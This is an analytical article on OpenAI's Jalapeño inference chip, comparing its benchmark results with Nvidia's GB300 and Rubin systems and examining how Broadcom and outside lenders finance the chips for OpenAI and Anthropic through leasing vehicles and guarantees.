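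InferenceX results usually come with more evidence. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), SemiAnalysis publishes logs and an accuracy check for every result and mostly uses public software setups. Anyone with a GB300 could try to repeat the Nvidia runs, but nobody outside OpenAI has a Jalapeño. The visit makes it unlikely that the speeds are wrong, but it does less to rule out a favourable choice of models and settings.

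### The results

In each cell, Jalapeño's result comes first and the Nvidia system's second. None of these runs used speculative decoding.

| Model | Nvidia system | Peak throughput (mixed tokens/s per kW) | Shortest time to full reply | Shortest time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 (1.9×) | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s (1.7×) | 0.69 ms vs 1.87 ms (2.7×) |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 (1.7×) | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s (3.6×) | 1.43 ms vs 5.90 ms (4.1×) |
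| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 (1.5×) | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s (3.4×) | 1.44 ms vs 5.48 ms (3.8×) |

The throughput column and the two time columns show opposite ends of the curve, so an operator can't get 18,195 tokens per second per kilowatt and a 1.56-second reply at the same time.

The throughput column can be converted into energy use at rated power. On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño processed 18.2 tokens per joule and the GB300 processed 11.9. A request of 9,000 tokens therefore took about 500 joules on Jalapeño, which an electric kettle uses in about a quarter of a second, and about 760 joules on the GB300.

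On the two bigger models, Jalapeño leads by much more in speed than in efficiency, which fits a design meant above all to cut delays.

Shan and colleagues conclude that, on several leading open models, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They had not been able to test Nvidia's Rubin or Google's newest TPU. But OpenAI also tested the first version of its own chip rather than the more efficient B0.

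### Throughput per chip

A comparison per kilowatt favours a chip with a low power rating. Multiplying each score by the rating gives the throughput of one package. For DeepSeek R1:

Jalapeño: 19,641 × 0.7 = 13,749 tokens per second

GB300: 11,781 × 1.4 = 16,493 tokens per second

So a single GB300 did 20% more work than a single Jalapeño. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Jalapeño (tokens/s per package) | Nvidia chip (tokens/s per package) | Higher result |
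|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59,814 | 53,952 (GB200) | Jalapeño, by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13,749 | 16,493 (GB300) | GB300, by 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12,737 | 16,607 (GB300) | GB300, by 30% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20% to 25% and calls OpenAI's choice of measure somewhat cherry-picked. It also notes that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS, the one model on which Jalapeño came out ahead per package.

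A different benchmark, MLPerf, gives an idea of what that result might have been. It is run by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. In its September 2026 round, 72 GB300s produced 1,197,710 tokens a second on GPT-OSS 120B and 72 GB200s produced 911,566, according to Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*. The GB300 was 31% faster. If it had the same advantage in InferenceX, a GB300 would process about 70,900 tokens a second, 19% more than Jalapeño, and Jalapeño's lead per kilowatt would shrink from 1.9 times to 1.7 times.

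An operator that can't get enough chips would want the most work from each package, but OpenAI is mainly short of power, so tokens per kilowatt matters more to it. The GB300 package contains two large compute dies and Jalapeño's contains one, so a 20% or 30% lead per package is less impressive than it sounds.

### Where the ratios of 54, 104 and 56 come from

OpenAI also published some far larger ratios. They compare throughput per kilowatt at the highest speed per user that the Nvidia system reached.

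| Model | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Jalapeño (mixed tokens/s per kW) | Nvidia system (mixed tokens/s per kW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 535 | 22,935 | 427 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 169 | 12,258 | 118 | 104.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 182 | 6,744 | 120 | 56.1 |

The Nvidia systems reached these speeds by doing almost no other work at the same time. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300's 118 tokens per second per kilowatt is only 1% of its peak. That is roughly what one user would produce with a whole group of GPUs to themselves. One request of 9,000 tokens in 5.99 seconds comes to about 1,500 tokens per second, which would occupy eight or nine GB300s at 165 tokens per second each. Shan and colleagues confirm that the GB200's result on GPT-OSS was measured with one user.

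Jalapeño can go much faster than 169 tokens a second, so at that speed it could still serve many users and worked at 62% of its peak. The ratio of 104 is Jalapeño's 1.7-fold lead at peak throughput multiplied by a factor of 62, which comes from comparing a well-used Jalapeño with a nearly idle GB300.

With Jalapeño, OpenAI could serve about eight users per kilowatt at 169 tokens a second each. On GB300s, one user at that speed would take about 13 kilowatts. An operator running an ordinary service would instead let the speed drop a little and put many more users on the same chips.

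The ratio falls quickly at lower speeds. On Kimi K2.5, it is 56 at 182 tokens a second, but at 100 tokens a second Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño at more than nine times the next best chip. The ratio between the two peaks is 1.5. Ibarra and colleagues describe 150 tokens a second as about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of leading models in July 2026, which puts fast mode at around 100 tokens a second. The factor of nine therefore applies to a premium service, while the 1.5 applies to work where nobody is waiting for the reply.

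The same effect inflates Nvidia's figures. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's throughput per megawatt was 5.4 times the GB300's at 300 tokens a second per user, but only because the GB300 had reached its "last, barely viable point". At slightly higher speeds the GB300 can't serve the model, so the ratio can't be calculated.

The large ratios still point to a real advantage. If customers will pay for very fast replies, Jalapeño can provide them without leaving most of the hardware idle. OpenAI expects to offer what it calls ultra-fast service at the efficiency of today's fast mode.

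### Speculative decoding

Accounts of the tests differ on whether the Nvidia systems used speculative decoding. ServeTheHome wrote that they used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño did not. OpenAI's charts label the main comparisons as single-token prediction, which means neither side used speculative decoding. The label is probably right, because ServeTheHome also describes a separate slide showing a GB300 running DeepSeek R1 with multi-token prediction, and those results differ from the main ones.

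On that slide, Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput per kilowatt falls from 1.7 times to about 1.5 times, and its lead in the time to a full reply falls from 3.6 times to 2.2 times. The GB300 would finish a reply in about 3.6 seconds instead of 6. Its peak throughput rises by only about 10%, because at the peak many users already keep the arithmetic units busy, which leaves little idle capacity for checking guesses.

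The ratio of 104 would also be far lower with multi-token prediction. Ibarra and colleagues report that the GB300 can serve DeepSeek R1 at up to 300 tokens a second per user with this technique. A speed of 169 is well within that range, so the same chips could serve more users at that speed.

Jalapeño could also improve, because it ran without speculative decoding in every published test. OpenAI's engineers expect multi-token prediction to make replies three to five times as fast at the same efficiency. The GB300 gained much less on DeepSeek R1, which OpenAI had picked partly because it suits the technique. OpenAI has not published measurements of the gain on Jalapeño.

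### Rated power and real power

At the 550 watts or less that Jalapeño actually drew, its peak on DeepSeek R1 would be at least 25 tokens per joule, instead of 19.6 at its rated power. OpenAI didn't report the GB300's actual draw, which may also have been below its rating. To match Jalapeño, the GB300 would have to draw no more than 660 watts on DeepSeek R1, which is less than half its rating, and no more than 717 watts on Kimi K2.5. A chip working at peak throughput is unlikely to draw that little, so Jalapeño's lead probably doesn't depend on using rated power.

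The equipment around the chip matters more. Including its share of the power for that equipment, each Jalapeño needs 1.25 kilowatts, 0.55 more than its rating. If each GB300 also needs an extra 0.55 kilowatts, which is a guess, its total is 1.95 kilowatts. Jalapeño's lead then falls from 1.7 times to 1.3 times on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.5 times to 1.2 times on Kimi K2.5. With multi-token prediction on the GB300, the lead on DeepSeek R1 would be about 1.2 times. Adding any equal amount of power per package would reduce the lead, because Jalapeño's rating is lower.

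Shan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting all the power a site draws from the utility. They also let the rival chips use multi-token prediction. Jalapeño still outperformed the Blackwell chips in almost all settings by that stricter measure.

### Long conversations and agents

Much of the work AI models now do is very different from giving a single answer to an 8,000-token prompt. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls the model again after each step, and its prompt grows every time. Quilici and colleagues recorded 393 such sessions at SemiAnalysis, all with Anthropic's Claude Code, and built a benchmark, AgentX, that replays them with their original timing. When they ran it on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median prompt had 88,000 tokens and the median answer had 413. Prompts were about 200 times as long as answers, compared with eight times in OpenAI's tests.

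Nearly all of each prompt repeats the previous one, so a good system reuses the stored KV cache. If 95% of an 88,000-token prompt is in the cache, the chip processes only 4,400 new tokens. If the software sends the request to a chip without the cache, that chip must process all 88,000, or 20 times as many. In one GB200 setup, sessions returned to the wrong chips, so the system found only 29% of the text in its caches when 96% was possible.

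Good results on short prompts don't guarantee good results on long conversations. According to Quilici and colleagues, AMD's MI355X ran the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on short requests from the day the model was released, but for the first week the standard open-source software on that chip was unusable for long conversations. Shan and colleagues make the same criticism of OpenAI's tests, and add that the three models tested were no longer the leading open ones. Nvidia and AMD had published AgentX results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Nvidia notes that SemiAnalysis has put the fixed-length tests into "maintenance mode".

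Jalapeño's hardware should suit long conversations, where decode consists largely of reading the KV cache. It has almost twice the GB300's memory bandwidth at half the rated power. The GB300's bandwidth is about 7.9 terabytes a second, based on Ibarra and colleagues' figure that Rubin has 2.8 times as much. TechRadar calculates that Jalapeño also has about 50% more memory per watt than the GB300. Capacity matters because a cache that doesn't fit has to go elsewhere. In one AgentX comparison, eight B300s kept 91% of the reusable text in high-bandwidth memory, while eight B200s, which have less memory, kept only 73% even with about half as many sessions.

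A system can move the overflow into the host computers' ordinary memory. Quilici and colleagues found that this works best when the hosts have 1.5 to 3 times as much memory as the accelerators set aside for caches. A Jalapeño rack has 24 terabytes of memory in its hosts and almost 30 in its accelerators. With a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, most of the accelerator memory would be free for caches. OpenAI may therefore benefit less from the overflow memory than operators with larger hosts, but will need it less often.

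The serving software is the bigger uncertainty. Quilici and colleagues still find fixed-length tests useful because they show how well the chip and its kernels perform on their own. OpenAI's results are therefore good evidence of the chip's performance, but only weak evidence of how well the service will perform when running on it.

OpenAI reported that Jalapeño's advantage grew on its own frontier models, but gave no figures. Shan and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an internal model wrote code with 1.2 milliseconds between tokens, or about 830 tokens a second.

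### Vera Rubin

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because Blackwell chips use the older HBM3E memory. Rubin uses HBM4, as Jalapeño does, and its complete package went to the factory in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño's. In August 2026, Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

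The best Rubin data at that point came from CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek R1 in July with prompts and answers the same length as OpenAI's. CoreWeave reported that Rubin produced up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 running 2025 software, at 150 tokens a second per user. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same data with GB300 results from July 2026. They found that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many at 200. They had not verified CoreWeave's numbers, which came from a pre-production rack.

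Shan and colleagues compared those Rubin results with Jalapeño's. Jalapeño produced more answer tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used speculative decoding. The two chips produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to become more cost-effective than Rubin once it also uses speculative decoding, partly because Broadcom's profit margins are lower than Nvidia's.

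Jalapeño's advantage over Rubin probably varies a lot with reply speed. Where replies can be slow, Rubin's nearly twofold lead over the GB300 is at least as large as the 1.5-fold lead that OpenAI reported for Jalapeño over a GB300 with multi-token prediction. At 100 tokens a second, Jalapeño's ninefold lead on Kimi K2.5 is far larger than Rubin's twofold lead on DeepSeek R1. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of counting power differ, but it suggests that Rubin is a close rival for bulk work and that Jalapeño's strength is fast replies.

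MLPerf's September round, in which the Rubin entries were previews, supports the same conclusion for bulk work. On DeepSeek R1 with no limit on response time, Rubin produced 16,435 tokens a second per chip and the GB300 9,393, a ratio of 1.75. When each user had to receive a token at least every 15 milliseconds, the ratio rose to 2.5. With Rubin rated at 1,800 watts, the ratios per watt are about 1.4 and 1.95. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput, but on a model that processes images as well as text.

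Nvidia's most striking published numbers are for agent work. In late August, the day after OpenAI's results, *NVIDIA says Vera Rubin boosts AI throughput per megawatt* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AgentX. Nvidia measured this itself at 160 tokens a second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The chips' specifications differ by much less than a factor of 30, so the GB300 was probably near the end of its range, as in OpenAI's own ratios.

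Later results were lower but still large. In October, vLLM (2026), which makes open-source software for running models, reported 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per chip on AgentX at equal speed per user. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported more than 10 times the throughput per watt of Nvidia's previous generation on a new MLPerf test of agent work.

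Software updates improve all of these chips after they ship. Nvidia credits software alone with gains of up to 1.6 times between the last two MLPerf inference rounds, about as much as Jalapeño's lead over the GB300 in peak efficiency. OpenAI's programmers have also moved quickly, going from running a model on 8 chips to running it on 32 in eight days. But OpenAI appears to have published no further Jalapeño results by early December 2026, on AgentX or any other benchmark, so the August runs are the only ones available to compare with Rubin's newer scores.

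## Who pays for the chips

When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their plan in October 2025, they had not worked out how OpenAI would pay for it. The Information, a technology news site, revealed this in May 2026, when it reported that financing for the first chips had run into trouble. A month later, Broadcom launched a program in which outside lenders pay for chips and AI companies lease them. Anthropic was the first customer. By October, Broadcom was reportedly trying to raise more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips.

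### The $18 billion dispute

The Information reported that the first phase covered 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño chips and would cost about $18 billion. Broadcom would finance it only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its own data centres and rent them to OpenAI, according to extracts in Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*.

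Forty per cent of the first phase is about $7.2 billion worth of chips, which would draw 520 megawatts. Broadcom would collect that money from Microsoft whatever happened to OpenAI, so the most it could lose would fall from $18 billion to $10.8 billion. OpenAI was still spending more cash than it took in, so its promise to pay was worth much less than Microsoft's. A person involved in the talks told The Information that a commitment from Microsoft would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back. The person cited Microsoft's decades of data-centre experience as well as its credit. Experience matters to a lender because chips earn nothing until they are installed and running.

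In an internal message, OpenAI executive Sachin Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term drag on the company, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. The rent Microsoft charged would have to cover the price of the chips, the cost of financing them, and presumably a profit, although OpenAI had designed the chip partly to avoid paying other companies' margins. Katti still wanted to go ahead for strategic reasons, and noted that the arrangement would apply only to the first chip.

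OpenAI had faced the same problem elsewhere. The Decoder reports that SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, had to cut a planned loan from $10 billion to $6 billion. SoftBank had offered OpenAI shares as security, and lenders couldn't reliably value shares in a private company.

Microsoft was free to refuse, and Katti's colleagues learned from the memo that a refusal would change the financing terms. Microsoft had not agreed by the time of the report. In June, OpenAI named Microsoft as one of the data-centre partners for Jalapeño, but a partner can house chips it doesn't own. Neither company appears to have announced a purchase by early December 2026.

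Despite the dispute, Tan said on Broadcom's investor call of 2 September that the 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 were on track, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked on the call how far OpenAI and Anthropic could choose their own chips when they relied on cloud companies for sites and money. Tan conceded that they relied on others for now, but he expected both to run their own data centres in time.

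### Lenders in place of Microsoft

By 8 May, Broadcom was already negotiating another source of money with Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms that lend privately to companies, according to Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026). On 9 June, the three launched the AI XPV Platform, which they intend to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing built on Broadcom's chips through 2028, for AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Apollo (2026). They did not say how they would divide the 20 gigawatts among the AI companies.

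The first deal, worth $35 billion, financed Anthropic's use of a little over 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps make. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how it works. A separate company, created only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

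Bankers call such a company a special purpose vehicle, or SPV. It holds the lease, the racks and the debt, so lenders know exactly which payments and equipment back their loan. This arrangement lets Anthropic get the chips without having to find $35 billion at the start, and lets Broadcom get paid for chips without lending the money itself.

The lenders pay in about 16 instalments as racks arrive, so the debt grows roughly in step with the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes the capital as committed, meaning the lenders have promised the later instalments in advance. This helps a company that has to plan data centres a year or more ahead.

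The debt comes in three layers, which add up to $34.5 billion. Quartz gives the terms:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

A1 and A2 are the senior debt, and B is the junior debt. Holders of A2 accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than holders of B because they are repaid first and because Broadcom guarantees A2. Epoch AI points out that the guarantee accounts for only part of the gap. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year at the start, so the guarantee on A2 saves Anthropic at most that much.

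The same rates show how much was at stake for OpenAI in the argument over Microsoft. A company that borrowed $18 billion and repaid it in five equal yearly payments would pay about $3.2 billion in interest at 5.75% and $4.8 billion at 8.5%. A strong guarantor would therefore save it up to $1.6 billion, nearly a tenth of the price of the chips. OpenAI might also have struggled to borrow the whole sum without a guarantor, since investors in the Anthropic deal took only $4.5 billion of unguaranteed debt.

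The junior layer also gives a rough idea of how risky lenders thought Anthropic was. If a default would cost them everything they had lent, their extra 2.75 points of interest would offset a default risk of just under 3% a year. They probably thought the risk was lower, because investors usually want to do better than break even on average.

### Following a default

Broadcom's promise is a residual-value guarantee, where residual value means what the chips are still worth when the lease breaks down. If Anthropic misses payments for a certain period, the SPV sells the chips to repay its lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever the holders of A1 and A2 are still owed, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Communications Today. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom can also take over the lease instead. It would probably do so if it could find another company to use the racks, because continued rent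 could bring in more than a hurried sale.

Suppose that Anthropic stops paying when the SPV owes $20 billion on the senior layers and $4.5 billion on the junior one. These amounts are invented, and so are the resale values in the table. Broadcom pays

senior debt − resale value

if the result is more than zero. The junior lenders receive whatever the sale brings in above $20 billion, up to the $4.5 billion that the SPV owes them.

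| Resale value | Senior lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders receive | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| $22 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |

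In the first case, the SPV's owners, who put in some of their own money, get the remaining $1.5 billion. The senior lenders are fully repaid in every case. The junior lenders lose first, and once the chips sell for less than $20 billion, Broadcom loses a dollar for each further dollar of lost value.

The senior layers total $30 billion, but Broadcom disclosed a maximum exposure of $29 billion, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters article published by KSL. This is probably because Anthropic will have started repaying before the last racks arrive, which keeps the senior debt below $30 billion. The exposure grows as the lenders pay their instalments, then shrinks with every lease payment. Broadcom's worst case is therefore a default soon after the last delivery, when nobody wants the chips.

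If Anthropic defaulted, its TPUs would probably resell for a low price. Anthropic is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI collapses or if newer chips make its TPUs too expensive to run, and in either case other companies would pay little for them. A lender who assumes the chips will fetch their normal second-hand price would underestimate the risk.

Lenders have accepted this kind of guarantee from Meta, for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and the bonds then traded in line with Meta's own debt, according to Communications Today. But Meta needed that building itself, whereas Broadcom's guarantee covers chips that a customer uses. A building with a power connection also keeps its value longer than chips do.

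OpenAI's chips would be harder to resell than TPUs. Google runs its own services on TPUs, so it is an obvious buyer if Anthropic fails. Only OpenAI uses Jalapeño. The August tests showed that the chip can run other companies' models, but a buyer would need OpenAI's kernels and serving software or have to write its own. The buyer might not be able to count on OpenAI's help just after a default. Lenders to OpenAI would therefore have good reason to ask Broadcom for a bigger guarantee, or to want a second user for the chip, such as Microsoft.

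### What a gigawatt costs

Published figures for the cost of a gigawatt of AI chips run from $11 billion to $40 billion. They differ so much mainly because they include different things.

| Figure | Power | Cost per gigawatt | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion, Jalapeño's first phase | 1.3 GW | $13.8 billion | Producing the chips |
| Up to $180 billion, the whole programme | 10 GW | up to $18 billion | Producing the chips, over several generations |
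| Broadcom's forecast AI revenue for 2027 and 2028 | about 30 GW | $11–12 billion | Everything Broadcom sells for AI, averaged over its customers |
| $34.5 billion, Anthropic's first deal | just over 1 GW | up to $34.5 billion | Complete TPU systems |
| Market price in October 2025 | 1 GW | about $35 billion | Chips alone |
| A competitor's figure in 2026 | 1 GW | about $40 billion | The competitor's own products |

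The first two figures come from The Information. At $18 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, each chip would cost roughly $18,000 if that capacity holds about a million Jalapeños. The $180 billion figure for the whole programme, which OpenAI code-named Nexus, is 30% higher per gigawatt. Part of the gap may reflect caution, since $180 billion was an upper estimate. Later chips will probably also carry more memory, which is getting more expensive. The Next Platform's early estimate of $160 billion to $200 billion for the whole programme now looks accurate.

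Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, worked out the third figure on Broadcom's September call. Broadcom expected AI revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028. It had also described customers' plans for about 10 gigawatts in the first year and 20 in the second. That makes $345 billion for 30 gigawatts, or $11.5 billion per gigawatt.

Tan replied that customers might not have all 30 gigawatts running by then, because some data centres would not be ready. If the revenue paid for only 25 gigawatts, it would come to $13.8 billion per gigawatt, the same as Jalapeño's first phase, though the match may be a coincidence. Some of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from switches for companies that don't buy its accelerators, and excluding those sales would lower the figure.

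Broadcom's revenue includes the high-bandwidth memory that it resells with each accelerator. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, told investors that the growing amount of memory was reducing the company's gross margin. Broadcom's revenue may not include everything in a rack, however. OpenAI's racks also need AMD processors with their own memory, and Celestica's circuit boards, power supplies and assembly.

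Bass and Ghaffary gave the market price of $35 billion in October 2025, when most buyers bought from Nvidia. They warned that nobody knew what Broadcom would charge. Rasgon said on the September call that a competitor had suggested the $40 billion figure. He did not name the competitor, but it was probably Nvidia, which sells complete racks with processors and networking.

### Half the cost of a GPU?

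Tan said on the September call that OpenAI could run its models on Jalapeño "at half the cost of a GPU". When Rasgon compared his own figure of $11 billion to $12 billion with the competitor's $40 billion, Tan said the comparison supported his point and that the true figure was less than half.

Most of the numbers support Tan. Jalapeño's first phase costs about 40% of the 2025 market price per gigawatt, and the upper estimate for the whole programme is 51%. Rasgon's figures put Broadcom's price at 29% of its competitor's. But Tan was comparing what Broadcom charges for its parts with what another supplier charges for more of the system. If OpenAI pays another $3 billion per gigawatt for processors, boards and assembly, which is only a guess, the first phase's cost rises from 40% to 48% of the market price.

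The Anthropic deal is harder to reconcile with Tan's claim. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of custom accelerators made with Broadcom's help, which is nearly the market price of GPUs. The sum covers complete systems and probably includes a payment to Google, which designed the TPU. OpenAI owes no such payment because it designed Jalapeño itself. Still, the deal shows that a low price for Broadcom's parts does not guarantee a low price for a working system.

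Chips are also only part of the cost of a data centre. Lenders provided $15.2 billion for five sites that will house Anthropic's TPUs and other computers, according to Epoch AI. The sites total 1.43 gigawatts, so the loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt. If that amount is added to the price of the chips, a gigawatt of Jalapeño would cost $24 billion to $29 billion, and a gigawatt of GPUs about $46 billion. Jalapeño would then save about 37% to 46% of the total, compared with around 50% to 60% of the price of the chips alone. Including the developers' own money would lower that percentage further.

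OpenAI cares most about the cost per token, which also depends on how much work the chips do per gigawatt. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced about 1.3 times as many tokens per gigawatt as the GB300, after allowing for the equipment around each chip. If Jalapeño also cost half as much per gigawatt, its chip cost per token would be 38% of the GB300's. Rubin, with the help of speculative decoding, roughly matched Jalapeño in tokens per dollar. Tan's claim therefore looks about right for the price of the accelerators compared with Nvidia's older chips, but OpenAI has not yet shown that its tokens will cost half as much as Rubin's.

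### More than $50 billion for OpenAI

In August, The Next Web calculated that the AI XPV partners had funded about a twentieth of their target. By then, Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion for its next deal. In early October, news outlets reported that it was also arranging more than $50 billion for the chips it was developing with OpenAI, and that Apollo and Blackstone were among the lenders in the talks. One of these reports, 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026), cites people familiar with the matter.

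The $50 billion loan could pay for very different amounts of computing capacity. At $13.8 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 3.6 gigawatts, enough for Jalapeño's first phase and a good part of what OpenAI plans to install in 2028. If it had to pay for complete systems at prices like Anthropic's, it would cover only about 1.4 gigawatts, and the whole loan would go to the first phase, which The Information had priced at $18 billion. The reports don't give a number of gigawatts, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

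The talks suggest that OpenAI and Broadcom were looking beyond Microsoft. In May, Broadcom wanted Microsoft's credit to back the first chips. In a deal like Anthropic's, outside lenders would supply the cash and Broadcom would back the loan with its own credit, taking on much of the risk it had wanted Microsoft to take. The October reports do not say whether Broadcom will guarantee the OpenAI loan or whether Microsoft is still part of the plan. The companies do not appear to have announced a completed deal by early December 2026.

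On 26 October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a second deal for Anthropic, providing $63 billion for another SPV that will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom's guarantee equals the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment. KSL puts that debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. The deal has the same structure as the AI XPV Platform, though the announcement doesn't mention the platform and Apollo isn't one of the lead lenders.

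Lenders took on Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's support for $4.5 billion of the debt in the June deal, or 13%, and for $19.5 billion in the October deal, or 31%. They had become more willing to rely on Anthropic itself, which fits Epoch AI's argument that each successful deal makes the next one easier. Anthropic's annualised revenue had also grown about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, so it too had more revenue to show lenders than when it first announced the chips.

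Broadcom's own capacity to give guarantees may be the tighter limit. The day after the October announcement, it filed a notice with the US securities regulator under the heading for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Adding $43.5 billion in guarantees to the earlier $29 billion brings the total to $72.5 billion. Guaranteeing the same 69% of a $50 billion OpenAI deal would raise it to about $107 billion. Broadcom ended its third quarter with $24 billion in cash and $59.6 billion of its own fixed-rate debt, after generating $13.7 billion of free cash flow that quarter.

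The actual exposure will be lower than these totals, because Anthropic will be paying off the first deal while lenders are still funding the next ones. But the guarantees are linked, because a slump in demand for AI could push Anthropic and OpenAI into default at the same time and lower the value of both companies' chips. KSL reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would increase if it did several such deals in a short period.

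The platform's full target of 20 gigawatts would cost about $280 billion at Jalapeño's first-phase price and $690 billion at the price of Anthropic's first deal, far more than Broadcom has guaranteed so far. Broadcom could hardly guarantee most of that, so either later lenders will have to accept more of the risk or the AI companies will have to pay for more of the chips out of their revenue.

### Suppliers funding their own sales

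Critics object that Broadcom is helping to pay for its own sales. Their clearest example is Broadcom's agreement to lend directly to Anthropic, separate from the June and October guarantees. Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, reports that Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom through convertible notes, a type of debt that can turn into shares. The money would cover about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPUs over five years. Anthropic discloses a possible conflict of interest in its prospectus, because Broadcom would be both its supplier and its lender.

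Ehsan describes a circular flow of money in which Broadcom lends to Anthropic, Anthropic spends the loan on computing, and the money returns to Broadcom as revenue. Broadcom can report that revenue at once, but it won't know for years whether Anthropic will repay the loan. If Anthropic fails, Broadcom loses a customer as well as the money it lent.

With a guarantee, the cash comes from outside lenders who judge the risk for themselves, but Broadcom has to cover losses if the buyer defaults. In the June deal, it guaranteed up to $29 billion on a purchase of about $34.5 billion, so a bad enough default could cost it most of what the chips had sold for and far more than its profit on them. Investors who see only the sales figures would underestimate that risk.

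According to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026), Thuener told investors that Broadcom was helping the two labs "bridge the gap" between the cash they have now and the large sums they need up front. She added that the platform served customers whose demand was already certain, and that Broadcom relied on outside partners for the money "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves". Broadcom might give "modest residual value guarantees" where necessary, which she considered low-risk because the labs' profits were improving and she expected the chips to hold their value.

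Two of these points now look weaker. The $42 billion loan was reported a month later, and a loan is direct financing. "Modest" also understates a guarantee of $29 billion, which was more than all the cash Broadcom had. When an analyst asked on the same call whether each further gigawatt would bring similar exposure, Thuener declined to give a maximum and said Broadcom would judge every deal separately.

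Tan defended the policy more bluntly, comparing the two labs to a pair of geniuses in a remote place who need help to get to college. He said Broadcom's other four accelerator customers can pay for themselves. But the two labs are also expected to become its largest customers, accounting for about 15 of the 20 gigawatts planned for 2028.

Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, thinks Broadcom had little choice but to follow its competitor Nvidia, which was putting a great deal of its own money behind its customers. That explains why Broadcom takes the risk, but, as Ehsan notes, matching a rival's offer is little evidence that the borrower can repay.

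Whether the labs can repay depends mostly on how much revenue each gigawatt earns. Tan said a gigawatt could bring in $30 billion a year. Anthropic's lease payments in its first deal should come to about $8 billion a year if it repays the $34.5 billion in equal installments at around 5.75% interest. Revenue at Tan's figure would be more than three times those payments.

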